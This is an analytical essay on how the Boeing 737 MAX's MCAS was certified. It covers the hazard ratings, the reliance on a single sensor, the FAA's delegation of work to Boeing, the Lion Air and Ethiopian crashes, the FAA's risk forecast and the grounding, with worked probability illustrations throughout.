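Under 14 CFR 25.1309, the more harm a malfunction could do, the rarer it has to be. A manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment, in which it considers what would happen if a system stopped working or did the wrong thing. The manufacturer puts each failure condition into one of four categories, and the category influences how many backups the design needs.

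The table gives the usual limits for the four categories. The last column applies them to a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, for a total of 3 million hours a year.

| Category | Effect | Highest permitted probability per flight hour | Events allowed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
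| Major | Significantly smaller margins, significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 | 30 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, and a crew too burdened to be relied on | 1 in 10 million | 0.3 (one in about 3 years) |
| Catastrophic | No continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion | 0.003 (one in about 330 years) |

KNKT lists stricter limits for the two milder categories, 1 in 10 million for major and 1 in 100,000 for minor. It takes them from a 1988 FAA circular that had no separate hazardous category.

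In May 2014 a Boeing email discussed what to do if MCAS failed to work when needed. The failure fell into the minor category if the crew got a warning and the major category if they did not. Boeing had sketched a dedicated warning light in November 2012 but dropped it. Boeing's chief engineer later testified that an existing light for the speed trim system, which also moves the stabilizer automatically, did the same job.

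Boeing rated the more dangerous possibility, that MCAS would push the nose down when it should not, as major in 2012 and kept that rating after the 2016 redesign. AirInsight, quoting the Indonesian findings, reports that Boeing therefore did not have to do two more rigorous analyses, which were required only for conditions rated hazardous or catastrophic. Failure modes and effects analysis works out the consequences of each part that might fail, while fault tree analysis works back from a dangerous outcome to the faults that could produce it. Either would probably have quickly revealed that MCAS relied on a single sensor. An error in the initial rating could therefore go undetected, because the rating determined whether Boeing had to do the analyses most likely to reveal it.

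### What the rating assumed about pilots

Boeing tested the hazard in late 2012 in an engineering flight simulator that moves like an aircraft. Its staff made the stabilizer move as MCAS would have moved it, both in a wind-up turn and in level flight. In one case it moved by the full 0.6 degrees, and in another as far as it would run in three seconds. Boeing rated both as major. KNKT sets out what the company assumed:

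- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to trim away the extra force on the column.
- They would follow the emergency steps they had learned by heart.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models and told the investigators that they were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Boeing allowed the crew three seconds to respond, which the Indonesian investigators considered wrong. But AirlineRatings notes that Boeing was following FAA guidance in making that assumption. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to failures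 needed updating, and asked whether certification took enough account of multiple alarms and the effect of surprise.

In the simulator tests, Boeing's staff moved the stabilizer directly instead of feeding in a false angle of attack. The test pilots therefore did not face the other effects of a bad sensor, such as warnings that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, or the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall. In service, crews would have to recognize the stabilizer's movement amid all of these, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

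When Boeing enlarged MCAS in 2016, it reconsidered the hazard rating using simulation and engineering analysis. It rated a full low-speed activation as minor in the simulator. The high-speed case was more severe, but MCAS's limit at high speed had barely changed, so Boeing kept the overall rating at major without flying that case again. AirlineRatings writes that Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator, but the Indonesian report by KNKT describes a low-speed test to MCAS's maximum authority. The report also states that in the tests MCAS reached and exceeded its limit before the pilots recovered, and that they could recover using only the elevators.

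That counts in Boeing's favour, since it suggests that even a slow crew could manage one activation. But AirlineRatings also reports that Boeing did not examine repeated false activations, which were the main danger of the new version. Boeing told the investigators in 2019 that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer. MCAS, however, stopped when the pilot used the trim switch and started again five seconds after the pilot let go, so the movement was intermittent and harder to recognise.

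### One sensor, with numbers

The invented fleet can illustrate the rating's effect on the sensor. Suppose an angle-of-attack sensor gives MCAS a falsely high reading once in a million flight hours. This round figure is probably of the right order of magnitude. A CNN count cited by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment, or about 14 a year. If US airlines fly 10 million flights a year averaging two hours, that is roughly 0.7 reports per million flight hours. Some of those faults would not have produced a high reading, and other faults surely went unreported.

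Over the fleet's 3 million flight hours a year, MCAS would then activate falsely on three flights. If every crew copes, these count as three major events, well below the limit of 30, so a design with a single sensor passes. It would fail under KNKT's stricter limit, which is only 0.3 major events a year for the fleet.

If Boeing had rated the condition as hazardous, a single sensor would have exceeded the allowed failure rate by a factor of ten. If Boeing had rated it as catastrophic, the factor would have been a thousand. In either case, Boeing would have needed a second sensor, with MCAS acting only when both reported a high angle. If the two sensors fail independently, the chance of both giving a false reading in the same hour is one in a trillion, well below even the catastrophic limit. FAA guidance also warns against letting any single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that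 failure is. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes this from a circular on small aircraft, but the principle applies to aircraft design generally.

Now suppose some crews respond too late and lose the aircraft:

| Share of crews that respond too late | Crashes per year | Compared with the catastrophic limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Within it |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.003 | At the limit |
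| 1 in 100 | 0.03 | 10 times too many |
| 1 in 10 | 0.3 | 100 times too many |

With a single sensor, the aircraft stays within the catastrophic limit only if at least 999 crews in 1,000 respond in time. If the sensors failed often enough to cause all 30 events a year that a major rating allows across the fleet, at least 9,999 crews in 10,000 would have to respond in time. Boeing therefore needed to know how the slowest crews would behave, which an average reaction time does not show.

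### The slow response in November 2012

Boeing had early evidence that a pilot could be slow to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. In a simulator session in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to one and described the result as "catastrophic".

Boeing recorded this in its MCAS requirements document. In a July 2015 version, it put the typical reaction time at about four seconds and noted that a reaction of more than 10 seconds had proved catastrophic because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. Boeing repeated the statement in later versions up to 2018, but kept the "major" rating and the single sensor, and did not pass the result to the FAA.

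The 2012 result showed that the same malfunction was major if the pilot took four seconds to respond and catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10. To keep the lower rating, Boeing needed good evidence that slow responses would be extremely rare, and this result was evidence against that. The slow response came from a professional test pilot in a planned session, who had fewer distractions than an airline crew surprised by the same fault. In Boeing's defense, a single slow run does not show how often crews would be slow, and a manufacturer cannot design every system around the worst reaction anyone has ever had. But Boeing could have run more tests with unprepared crews, or made the design less dependent on them.

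### The engineers' questions in 2015 and 2016

On 17 December 2015, a Boeing engineer who was also an authorized representative of the FAA asked in an email whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures" or whether the system did some checking. At the time, MCAS could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 degrees. Three months later, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS continued to read only one sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that Boeing did not investigate concerns like this one thoroughly enough and in some cases dismissed them.

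On 13 June 2016 a test pilot flying a low-speed manoeuvre found that the redesigned MCAS was working against his attempts to trim the aircraft. The engineer who had asked about the sensor looked at the flight data, saw that the "ratchiness" of MCAS was making the aircraft oscillate, and recommended following up the issue through Boeing's problem-reporting system. One of the test pilots then entered it in the system.

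Two days after the flight, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues, "What happens when we have faulty AOA or Mach number?" (Mach number is speed relative to the speed of sound.) Another replied that "if they are faulty then MCAS shuts down immediately". This was wrong for the kind of fault that mattered most, a sensor giving a believable but false angle. A computer can often detect a sensor that has gone dead or gives an impossible value. To detect a believable error, it generally needs something to compare the reading with, and MCAS did not use the second sensor for that.

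On 16 June another engineer asked whether the trim problem was a matter of safety or of certification. A colleague who replied four days later did not think it was a safety issue, except that pilots countering MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning a stabilizer far out of position. This was the main danger of repeated activation, and the colleague had described it more than two years before the first crash.

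At a Boeing review meeting on 22 June, the participants largely accepted the reassuring view in the emails. The company later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its technical experts and pilots had considered that a faulty sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly, but had decided against a redesign because crews could handle this with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures".

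The experts may have held this view sincerely, and they had far more relevant experience than most of their later critics. But they answered a doubt about whether pilots would cope by assuming that they would. Boeing's own, stricter requirements stated that MCAS should "not interfere with dive recovery" and should have no objectionable interaction with the way pilots flew the aircraft. The test pilot had already found MCAS working against him in June 2016, nine months before the FAA certified the MAX.

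## What Boeing's delegated engineers knew and what the FAA was told

The engineer who followed up on the June 2016 test flight was one of Boeing's authorized representatives, so he was supposed to act for the FAA as well as his employer. Boeing reviewed his concern about MCAS activating repeatedly, decided there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that nobody told the FAA.

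The FAA delegated work it should have kept, Boeing did not give the agency important information, and the agency had too few people who knew enough to ask for it. The common explanation that Boeing certified its own aircraft is partly right, but it treats these three failures as one. A regulator could correct any one of them and still miss the danger because of the other two.

In June 2020 the Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the inspector general's office, published a timeline of the certification. The transportation secretary had requested it nine days after the second crash, and it contained no recommendations. Together with the House committee's findings, it gives this order of events:

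| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator | Does not hear of it |
| 2013 | An authorized representative approves describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system | Delegates 28 of 87 certification items, but at first keeps MCAS |
| December 2015 | An authorized representative asks whether one faulty sensor could mislead MCAS | Does not hear of it |
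| March 2016 | The programme's leaders approve the enlarged MCAS | Flight-test staff know of the change, but certification engineers do not |
| June 2016 | An authorized representative raises repeated activation | Does not hear of it |
| November 2016 | Staff present a survey on undue pressure | Has now delegated 79 of 91 items, including the plans covering MCAS |
| March 2017 | Receives the amended type certificate | Certifies the first MAX model |
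| Later in 2017 | Keeps delivering aircraft with an alert that does not work | Does not hear of it |

### Work the FAA handed over

In 2013 the FAA kept 59 of the 87 items for its own engineers. By November 2016, four months before certification, the list had grown to 91 items and the FAA kept only 12. Boeing's share had risen from 32 per cent to 87 per cent. If nothing had dropped off the list, the FAA had handed over at least 47 items that it had originally kept.

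The House committee takes these counts from the inspector general's timeline and calls the items tasks or activities. The 87 per cent included the flight-control and stabilizer plans that covered MCAS, according to *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, a Fierce Sensors news report on a later audit by the inspector general's office.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review put the initial share higher, perhaps because it counted at a different date. It reported that the FAA had at first delegated acceptance of about 40 per cent of the certification plans to Boeing. The panel thought that the FAA seldom delegated this step, though it did not study other companies exhaustively.

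The FAA considered MCAS at the start. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that it delegated final approval to Boeing only late in the process. According to a press account cited by Almond, an internal FAA review found that senior officials had not scrutinised the MCAS safety assessments and had relied on the judgment of Boeing's designees that MCAS was not critical to safety.

The evidence on why the FAA delegated so much is thinner. In *Delegated to Boeing*, a press report reposted on a pilots' forum, several FAA technical experts recall managers pushing them to work faster as certification went on. The MAX was then nine months behind the A320neo. The experts are unnamed and spoke after the crashes, but the counts fit their account. A regulator may also delegate more items as a project matures because its engineers have come to understand them, which is how delegation is supposed to work. But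 MCAS had become more dangerous in the meantime.

### Where the 96 per cent comes from

A popular claim is that Boeing "self-certified" 96 per cent of the MAX. An online encyclopedia article, *Organization Designation Authorization*, says more narrowly that by 2018 the FAA was letting Boeing certify 96 per cent of its own work. The likeliest source of the figure is an investigation of FAA delegation that *The New York Times* published in late July 2019 and AirInsight's *Another Issue for MAX?* (2019) summarised.

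In that version, the number covers Boeing's certification work in general in 2018, the year after the FAA approved the MAX. The inspector general's timeline, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, has a similar figure. According to FAA data, four US manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft that year. AVweb's *FAA Doesnt Do Most Aircraft Certification Work* gives more than 90 per cent for manufacturers generally and credits the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Boeing's 96 per cent would have been close to normal for the industry. The documented figure for the MAX itself is 87 per cent.

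These percentages don't measure how much of the danger the FAA had delegated, because a cabin fitting and a flight control can each count as one activity. Suppose a project has 100 items, five of which could bring down the aircraft. A regulator that keeps only those five will examine every serious hazard, while one that keeps 50 of the others will examine none, even though it delegates far less. The FAA kept only 12 items on the MAX, but the bigger problem was that MCAS was not among them.

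### Information that stayed at Boeing

The FAA aims to concentrate on new features, so which features it reviews itself depends partly on how the manufacturer describes them. In June 2013 Boeing staff discussed what to call MCAS. They feared that if they emphasised that it was a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name inside the company and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the older speed trim system. An authorized representative approved this.

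Boeing disputed that reading in September 2020, when its lawyer wrote to the House committee that the staff had only agreed to keep the MCAS name. The committee replied in its report that the letter left out the rest of the record, including the decision on what to tell outsiders. The committee's argument is stronger. But the record does not establish that the description caused the FAA to delegate MCAS, because the agency was still keeping responsibility for approving the system at that stage.

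Boeing's bigger omission concerned the 2016 expansion of MCAS. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing failed to submit certification documents on the changes, including the large increase in MCAS's power to lower the nose. Any description of MCAS that the FAA's certification engineers had on file was therefore out of date.

Courthouse News reports that government staff involved in the flight tests knew about the change, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. "Withheld" is therefore too strong a word if it suggests that Boeing kept the redesign secret from the whole agency. Still, telling the flight-test staff was a poor substitute for revising the documents, because people on a test flight mostly learn how a system behaves when it works. The certification engineers would have had to ask what a false sensor reading could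 do.

The inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. The office blamed limits in the FAA's guidance and processes for a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. Boeing had kept the hazard rating for MCAS at "major" after redesigning the system, so anyone who looked only at the rating would have seen no reason to reopen the analysis.

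The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS as one complete function, and that the safety analysis was spread across so many documents that it was hard to judge whether MCAS complied.

A hypothetical example shows how reviewers can miss a danger this way. One document explains that MCAS may move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees, which it needs to do near a stall. Another rates a false activation as major because the crew will trim against it. A third, from the sensor team, gives an acceptable failure rate for a single vane. No single document covers what happens when the vane keeps giving false readings, MCAS activates again and the crew is also dealing with a false stall warning, so three reviewers could each approve their document without anyone asking about it.

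The international panel concluded that the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, which covers modified aircraft, and that the process worked for separate changes. But the process did not require an analysis of how every change might interact with the rest of the aircraft. The House committee thinks this gap also affected the designers, who treated MCAS as a small addition to a familiar aircraft.

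### What the authorized representatives did not pass on

The House committee describes four cases in which authorized representatives left the FAA uninformed. One was the 2013 decision on how to describe MCAS, and another was the 2016 concern about repeated MCAS activation. In a third, several representatives knew of the 10-second simulator result between 2015 and 2018, and none of them told the FAA.

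The fourth case concerns the angle-of-attack disagree alert, which tells pilots when the two sensors give different readings. The approved design included the alert on every MAX, but it did not work on most of them because the software had tied it to an optional cockpit display that many airlines had not bought. An authorized representative failed to tell the FAA about this in 2017. Boeing knew of the fault and kept delivering aircraft without informing the agency or the buyers.

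The alert could not have stopped MCAS, although it would have pointed pilots and mechanics to a faulty sensor. The FAA did not class it as critical to safety. But an aircraft's airworthiness certificate required it to match the approved design, and an aircraft without a working alert did not. This is the clearest of the four cases because it involved an actual departure from a requirement.

In the other cases, it is harder to say that a representative broke a rule. The House committee found no specific requirement for representatives to report safety concerns to the FAA. The representatives' task was to decide whether the evidence in front of them met the regulations, and the regulations allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond quickly. On that narrow view of the job, a slow response in a simulator was outside their responsibility.

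Boeing's procedures encouraged the narrow view. According to the international panel, representatives could contact the FAA's Boeing office directly only on technical matters, to understand a documented method of showing compliance. A general worry that pilots might not cope with MCAS might not have qualified.

Once colleagues had explained away the questions about the single sensor and repeated activation, there may have seemed to be nothing left to report. The committee concludes that Boeing's representatives "were impaired from acting independently". The four cases show that the FAA could not rely on the representatives for information. The cases are weaker evidence of why, because an engineer who fears his manager and one who honestly accepts a colleague's answer will both keep quiet.

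### The 2016 survey on undue pressure

Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure and 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the House committee a presentation of the results, dated November 2016.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes the first result in two ways. In the body of its report, it writes that 39 per cent perceived potential undue pressure, but in its list of findings it writes that they had "experienced" it. An employee can see the potential for pressure in a job without having felt any, so the milder wording is safer to quote. Both percentages cover only the people who answered the survey, so it would be wrong to apply them to all 1,500 members of Boeing's unit and conclude that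 nearly 600 were under pressure.

Teal and Leverkuhn, the programme's leaders, told committee staff that they knew of the survey. Both dismissed undue pressure as a significant problem.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review also reported signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives and suggested conflicting priorities as a possible cause. The inspector general's office had evidence of such pressure from the same years, though Insurance Journal notes that none of those issues related directly to the MAX. In 2021 the office concluded that the structure of Boeing's unit still did not ensure that its members were independent enough, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

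Fear alone probably does not explain the silence about the 10-second result. If three representatives knew of it and each had an independent 29 per cent chance of being afraid to speak up, the chance that all three were afraid would be only about 2 per cent. The true chance would be higher, because colleagues who share a manager tend to share fears. But the 29 per cent figure concerns reporting pressure, which may be more awkward than reporting a test result. It seems more likely that at least some of them did not think it was their job to tell the FAA.

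### The expertise the FAA lacked

An FAA engineer could have asked for the missing information, but a staff shortage in the agency's Boeing office made that less likely. Delegation had probably made the shortage worse. The international panel thought the office's engineers might lack the technical insight to assess whether the MAX complied, because they had been so little involved in it. Engineers learn a design by working on it, so an agency that delegates the work loses some of its ability to judge the results, which gives it a reason to delegate more.

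Hart (2019), who had chaired the international panel, said in *Testimony Submitted to the Senate Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee* that aviation regulators everywhere were finding it harder to hire and keep leading experts in fast-moving technologies. He thought this would probably make some form of delegation increasingly necessary. The panel took no position on whether delegation was desirable, but it recommended making the American system less bureaucratic so that it would not stifle communication about the aircraft.

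The panel believed that FAA specialists would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls if they had known all its details. That is plausible, but the panel had the benefit of hindsight. Boeing's own specialists knew the details in June 2016 and decided that pilots would cope. Specialists outside Boeing, with no delivery date to meet, might have been harder to convince of that.

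The example of manufacturers A and B helps to show why it is worth keeping the three failures apart. There, cutting corners paid against a careful rival unless the inspector had at least a 45 per cent chance of noticing a gap. To notice a gap like the one in MCAS, the regulator must have kept the item, received the relevant facts and assigned someone able to understand them. Suppose each of these is true half the time, independently of the others:

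| What the regulator repairs | Chance of noticing the gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5 per cent |
| One of the three weaknesses | 25 per cent |
| Two of the three | 50 per cent |
| All three | 100 per cent |

Taking work back from the manufacturer would double the regulator's chances here, but they would still be well below 45 per cent. In practice the three are linked, because an agency that does more of the work itself will also learn more and keep better engineers. A reform could therefore achieve somewhat more than the table suggests, though probably not quickly.

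### When FAA managers overruled their specialists

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes two cases in which senior managers overruled safety recommendations from FAA specialists. In one, the specialists feared that debris from a bursting engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables. The other involved the 787's lightning protection. The committee concluded that the managers had acted to support Boeing's business interests.

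AirInsight, summarising *The New York Times*, gives a different explanation of what seems to be the same rudder problem. It says the FAA's delegation of decisions to Boeing left the MAX short of the agency's guidelines "for protecting flight controls". Both accounts could be true if managers overruled the specialists and then let Boeing approve the result. But they suggest different remedies, because keeping a decision inside the FAA does not help if the managers there side with the manufacturer.

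A decision in Boeing's favour was not necessarily improper. Managers are entitled to disagree with specialists, and someone has to weigh a remote danger against the cost of removing it. The Changed Product Rule itself lets a manufacturer meet an older requirement where the newer one would be impractical or add little to safety. To establish a bias, we would need to know how often managers overruled specialists who had sided with Boeing, and two cases are not enough to determine that.

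A survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff makes the committee's suspicion more credible. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, conducted it for the agency between October 2019 and February 2020 and invited all 7,147 employees. Only 1,814, about 25 per cent, responded, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to do so. MITRE also held 25 focus groups and 17 interviews with executives and labour leaders.

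In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 per cent of those who answered thought external pressure, such as from industry, got in the way of safety decisions, and 54 per cent thought the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately. One employee wrote of industry, "They just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want." Across the whole safety organisation, 69 per cent were comfortable reporting safety concerns, but 49 per cent did not report them because they believed nobody would act. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18 per cent were in both groups.

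## The two crashes and the grounding (2018 to 2020)

### One flight that landed and two that crashed

Three airline crews faced the fault that Boeing's engineers had discussed in 2016, and one of them landed safely. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to the left side of a MAX. A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, so it read about 21 degrees too high. That evening the aircraft took off for Jakarta with the captain's stick shaker vibrating to warn of a stall. When the crew raised the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down.

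After three of these movements, the captain cut power to the stabilizer's motor with two switches on the centre console. When he turned the power back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again. For the rest of the flight the crew trimmed the aircraft by turning a wheel by hand. A third pilot was also in the cockpit, travelling as a passenger. In the aircraft's log the captain reported faulty speed and altitude readings, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches.

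The next morning, another crew flew the same aircraft as flight 610. The stick shaker activated again, along with alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. While the first officer searched for a checklist, the captain kept trimming the nose back up. MCAS activated more than 20 times, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Near the end, the captain handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to cancel those from MCAS, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

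On the Ethiopian Airlines flight of 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees just after take-off, while the right one showed about 15. MCAS gave four commands:

1. The first moved the stabilizer nose-down for about nine seconds.
2. The captain trimmed part of the way back. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS moved the stabilizer again, and the crew then used the cutout switches.
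3. The third had no effect because the motor was off.
4. The crew could not turn the trim wheel by hand, because the engines were still at take-off power and the air pressed hard on the tail at that speed. They apparently switched the motor back on and trimmed briefly. MCAS then gave its fourth command, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

The Ethiopian crew had an advantage over the Lion Air pilots, because Boeing and the FAA had by then told airlines how to respond.

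### The directive that left out MCAS

The FAA did a preliminary risk assessment on 5 November 2018, a week after the Lion Air crash, and decided it had to act urgently. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin the next day. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. The directive required crews to use the procedure for a runaway stabilizer if the stabilizer moved by itself and they noticed any of nine other symptoms, such as a stick shaker on one side.

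Neither document named MCAS. According to *The New York Times*, an FAA manager had engineers delete the only mention of it at the last minute. Stephen Dickson, who became the FAA's administrator in 2019, later told Congress that using a name that wasn't in the pilots' manuals could have caused confusion in an emergency. He thought it was more important for pilots to recognise a runaway stabilizer than to troubleshoot MCAS.

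Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed in written answers to the House committee. She said the directive did not adequately explain to pilots how MCAS worked and required no training. She also thought the symptoms differed too much from those of an ordinary runaway stabilizer for pilots to diagnose the problem quickly.

The omission of MCAS's name probably did not decide the outcome of the second crash, because Boeing described the system by name in a message to airlines on 10 November 2018, after many of them had asked for information. Most MAX pilots had not heard of it before. Endsley's point about training is stronger, because the Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches and still lost the aircraft. The remedy required pilots to take several steps in the right order, within seconds, while other alarms sounded.

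Boeing continued to resist more training. In January 2019 it proposed teaching pilots about MCAS at Level A, the lowest training level, which involves only reading. On 1 March the FAA agreed to evaluate the idea and scheduled simulator tests for 13 March, but warned that MCAS might not qualify, because Level A is for differences that a pilot could forget without danger.

### A forecast of 15 crashes

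The FAA also assessed the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. It used its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which estimates how often a fault will occur across a fleet, how often it will end in an accident and how many people will die. The analysis, dated 3 December 2018, went to a review board in the FAA's Seattle certification office eight days later.

The FAA assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and last 30 years, and that 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond properly to a false activation. It also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board and five bystanders for every 100 occupants. From these assumptions, the FAA estimated that there would be more than 15 crashes and over 2,900 deaths, or about one crash every two years, even with the emergency directive in force.

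At a failure rate of 1 crew in 100, 15 crashes imply about 1,500 false activations over the life of the fleet. If those stay the same, the forecast changes in proportion to the assumption about crews:

| Share of crews that fail | Crashes in 30 years | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 20 years |
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 2 years |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | About 10 weeks |

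By December 2018, two airline crews had faced the fault, and one had crashed. If only 1 crew in 100 failed to handle it, the chance of at least one failure in two flights would be about 2 per cent. Two flights are a very small sample, and neither crew had seen the directive, but they were the only experience from airline service, and they pointed to a much higher failure rate. So did Boeing's 2012 simulator result, which the company had not shared with the FAA.

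Even on the FAA's assumption, 15 crashes would mean one every 29 million flight hours if each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year. That rate is about 35 times the certification limit for a catastrophic failure, which is one per billion flight hours. The FAA allowed the MAX to keep flying with a risk it would not knowingly have approved in a new design.

The main reason was that the FAA did not expect MCAS to stay as it was for 30 years. Its analysis assumed a fix by July 2019, and Insurance Journal reports that Boeing was working towards 12 April. Most of the forecast crashes would have come much later, in a much larger fleet. Fifteen crashes in 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one for every 9,600 aircraft-years (an aircraft-year is one aircraft flying for one year). If an average of 350 MAXs flew during the eight months before July, the chance of a crash that killed everyone aboard in that time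 was about 2.4 per cent, or 1 in 40. An official who trusted the 1-in-100 figure could have thought that tolerable.

The FAA and Boeing also saw the pilot as part of the design. In November 2018 a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that MCAS was not vulnerable to a single failure because "the function and trained pilot are part of the system". But the pilots had not known until that month that MCAS existed. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, gave House investigators much the same argument as the Boeing official, and said that learning about the single sensor and the 2016 redesign had raised no serious red flags for him.

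It is unclear how far up the agency the forecast went. Bahrami said he did not know its details, and the FAA declined to tell the House committee who had seen it. On 14 February 2019, Bahrami and colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's chair as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

The inspector general's office reviewed these decisions in 2023. According to HSToday, a security news site, it found that the FAA had followed its usual process but had not updated its guidance in over a decade and had no quantified data on how pilots react to unusual situations. The FAA therefore had no good way to check the number about pilots used in the forecast.

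### The review that found no violation

Boeing presented its account of MCAS to the FAA on 17 December 2018. It acknowledged that one assessment had identified false data from a single sensor but had not analysed it. It also acknowledged that it had finished this assessment before enlarging MCAS and never repeated it. One hazard table still gave the old, smaller limits. Boeing had treated repeated activation as no worse than a single activation. It concluded that none of this broke the rules or its own procedures.

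In January 2019 the FAA's Boeing office began its own review, the agency's first detailed analysis of MCAS. Insurance Journal reports that the review gave some of the certification engineers their first full picture of how the system worked. The review's draft of 8 February found no non-compliance and listed some assumptions about MCAS as opportunities for improvement that did not require corrective action.

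The reviewers found that Boeing could support some details of its case only with emails and internal memos that did not appear in the certification plans. The FAA never finished the report. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed, and an employee opened and printed it the next day.

The draft was not the agency's final view, and senior managers might have changed it. But by then the FAA had officially declared the MAX unsafe to fly without a special procedure, forecast repeated crashes and asked Boeing for new software. FAA engineers still could not find a rule that Boeing had broken. The rules allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond, so evidence that they might fail to respond did not make the original approval non-compliant.

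### Three days in March 2019

Ethiopian Airlines grounded its own MAX aircraft on the day of the crash, 10 March, and other authorities soon followed:

| Date | Other authorities | The FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounds the MAX | Tells other regulators it has no data to justify action |
| 12 March | Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and others have grounded it | States in the evening that it sees "no basis to order grounding" |
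| 13 March | Canada grounds it | Grounds it at 3 p.m. |

The FAA had received satellite tracking data on 11 March but could not readily compare it with the more detailed Lion Air data. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing asked for an urgent call with Bahrami. Boeing's staff overlaid the two aircraft's flight paths and reported that investigators had found a part showing that the Ethiopian aircraft's flaps were up, as they had to be for MCAS to operate. Bahrami then told the acting administrator that they needed to ground the fleet.

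Some FAA engineers had wanted to ground the plane earlier, according to inspector general findings reported in *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* (Shepardson, 2023). One of them drafted a new risk estimate on 12 March. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* gives the estimated risk as 13 times the FAA's standard, with a 25 per cent chance of another accident within 60 days. Managers did not review the estimate because it lacked detailed flight data.

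For a fleet of 387 aircraft, that is roughly one crash every 250 aircraft-years, nearly 40 times the rate the FAA had forecast in December. The new estimate was rough but closer to the MAX's actual record of two crashes in fewer than 300 aircraft-years.

News reports differ on whether managers overruled their staff, but the accounts are compatible, since managers can reject a recommendation for an honest reason. AVweb's *FAA Brass Overruled Engineers On MAX Grounding* reports that officials in Washington and Seattle rejected calls for an immediate grounding. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* stresses that emails from those days support the officials' explanation that they were waiting for better data, and adds that early information about how the crew configured the aircraft suggested MCAS might not be involved.

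The FAA wanted proof of a link between the two crashes before it grounded the aircraft, while China and the European authorities grounded it first and then waited for proof. On the engineer's estimate, the three-day delay in March carried about a 1.4 per cent risk of a third crash. At the same rate, the four months between the crashes carried a risk of more than one in three, so the decisions of November and December mattered far more than the March delay.

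### What Boeing had to change

The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) refers to seven safety issues behind the accidents. The main design changes were these:

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| One false sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree |
| MCAS repeated its command every time the pilot stopped trimming | It acts once, and can act again only after the angle of attack has returned to normal |
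| Repeated commands could overpower the elevators | MCAS stops while the pilot still has enough elevator movement to control the nose |
| The sensor-disagreement alert did not work on most aircraft | The alert works on all of them |
| A rare computer fault could also drive the stabilizer | Two flight computers check each other and shut down a false command |

Boeing and the FAA discovered the computer fault when they finally analysed MCAS as part of the whole system. The fault was extremely unlikely, but surviving it depended on how fast the pilots reacted. The FAA now required that surviving any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on pilot reaction speed, which reversed the assumption behind the original design.

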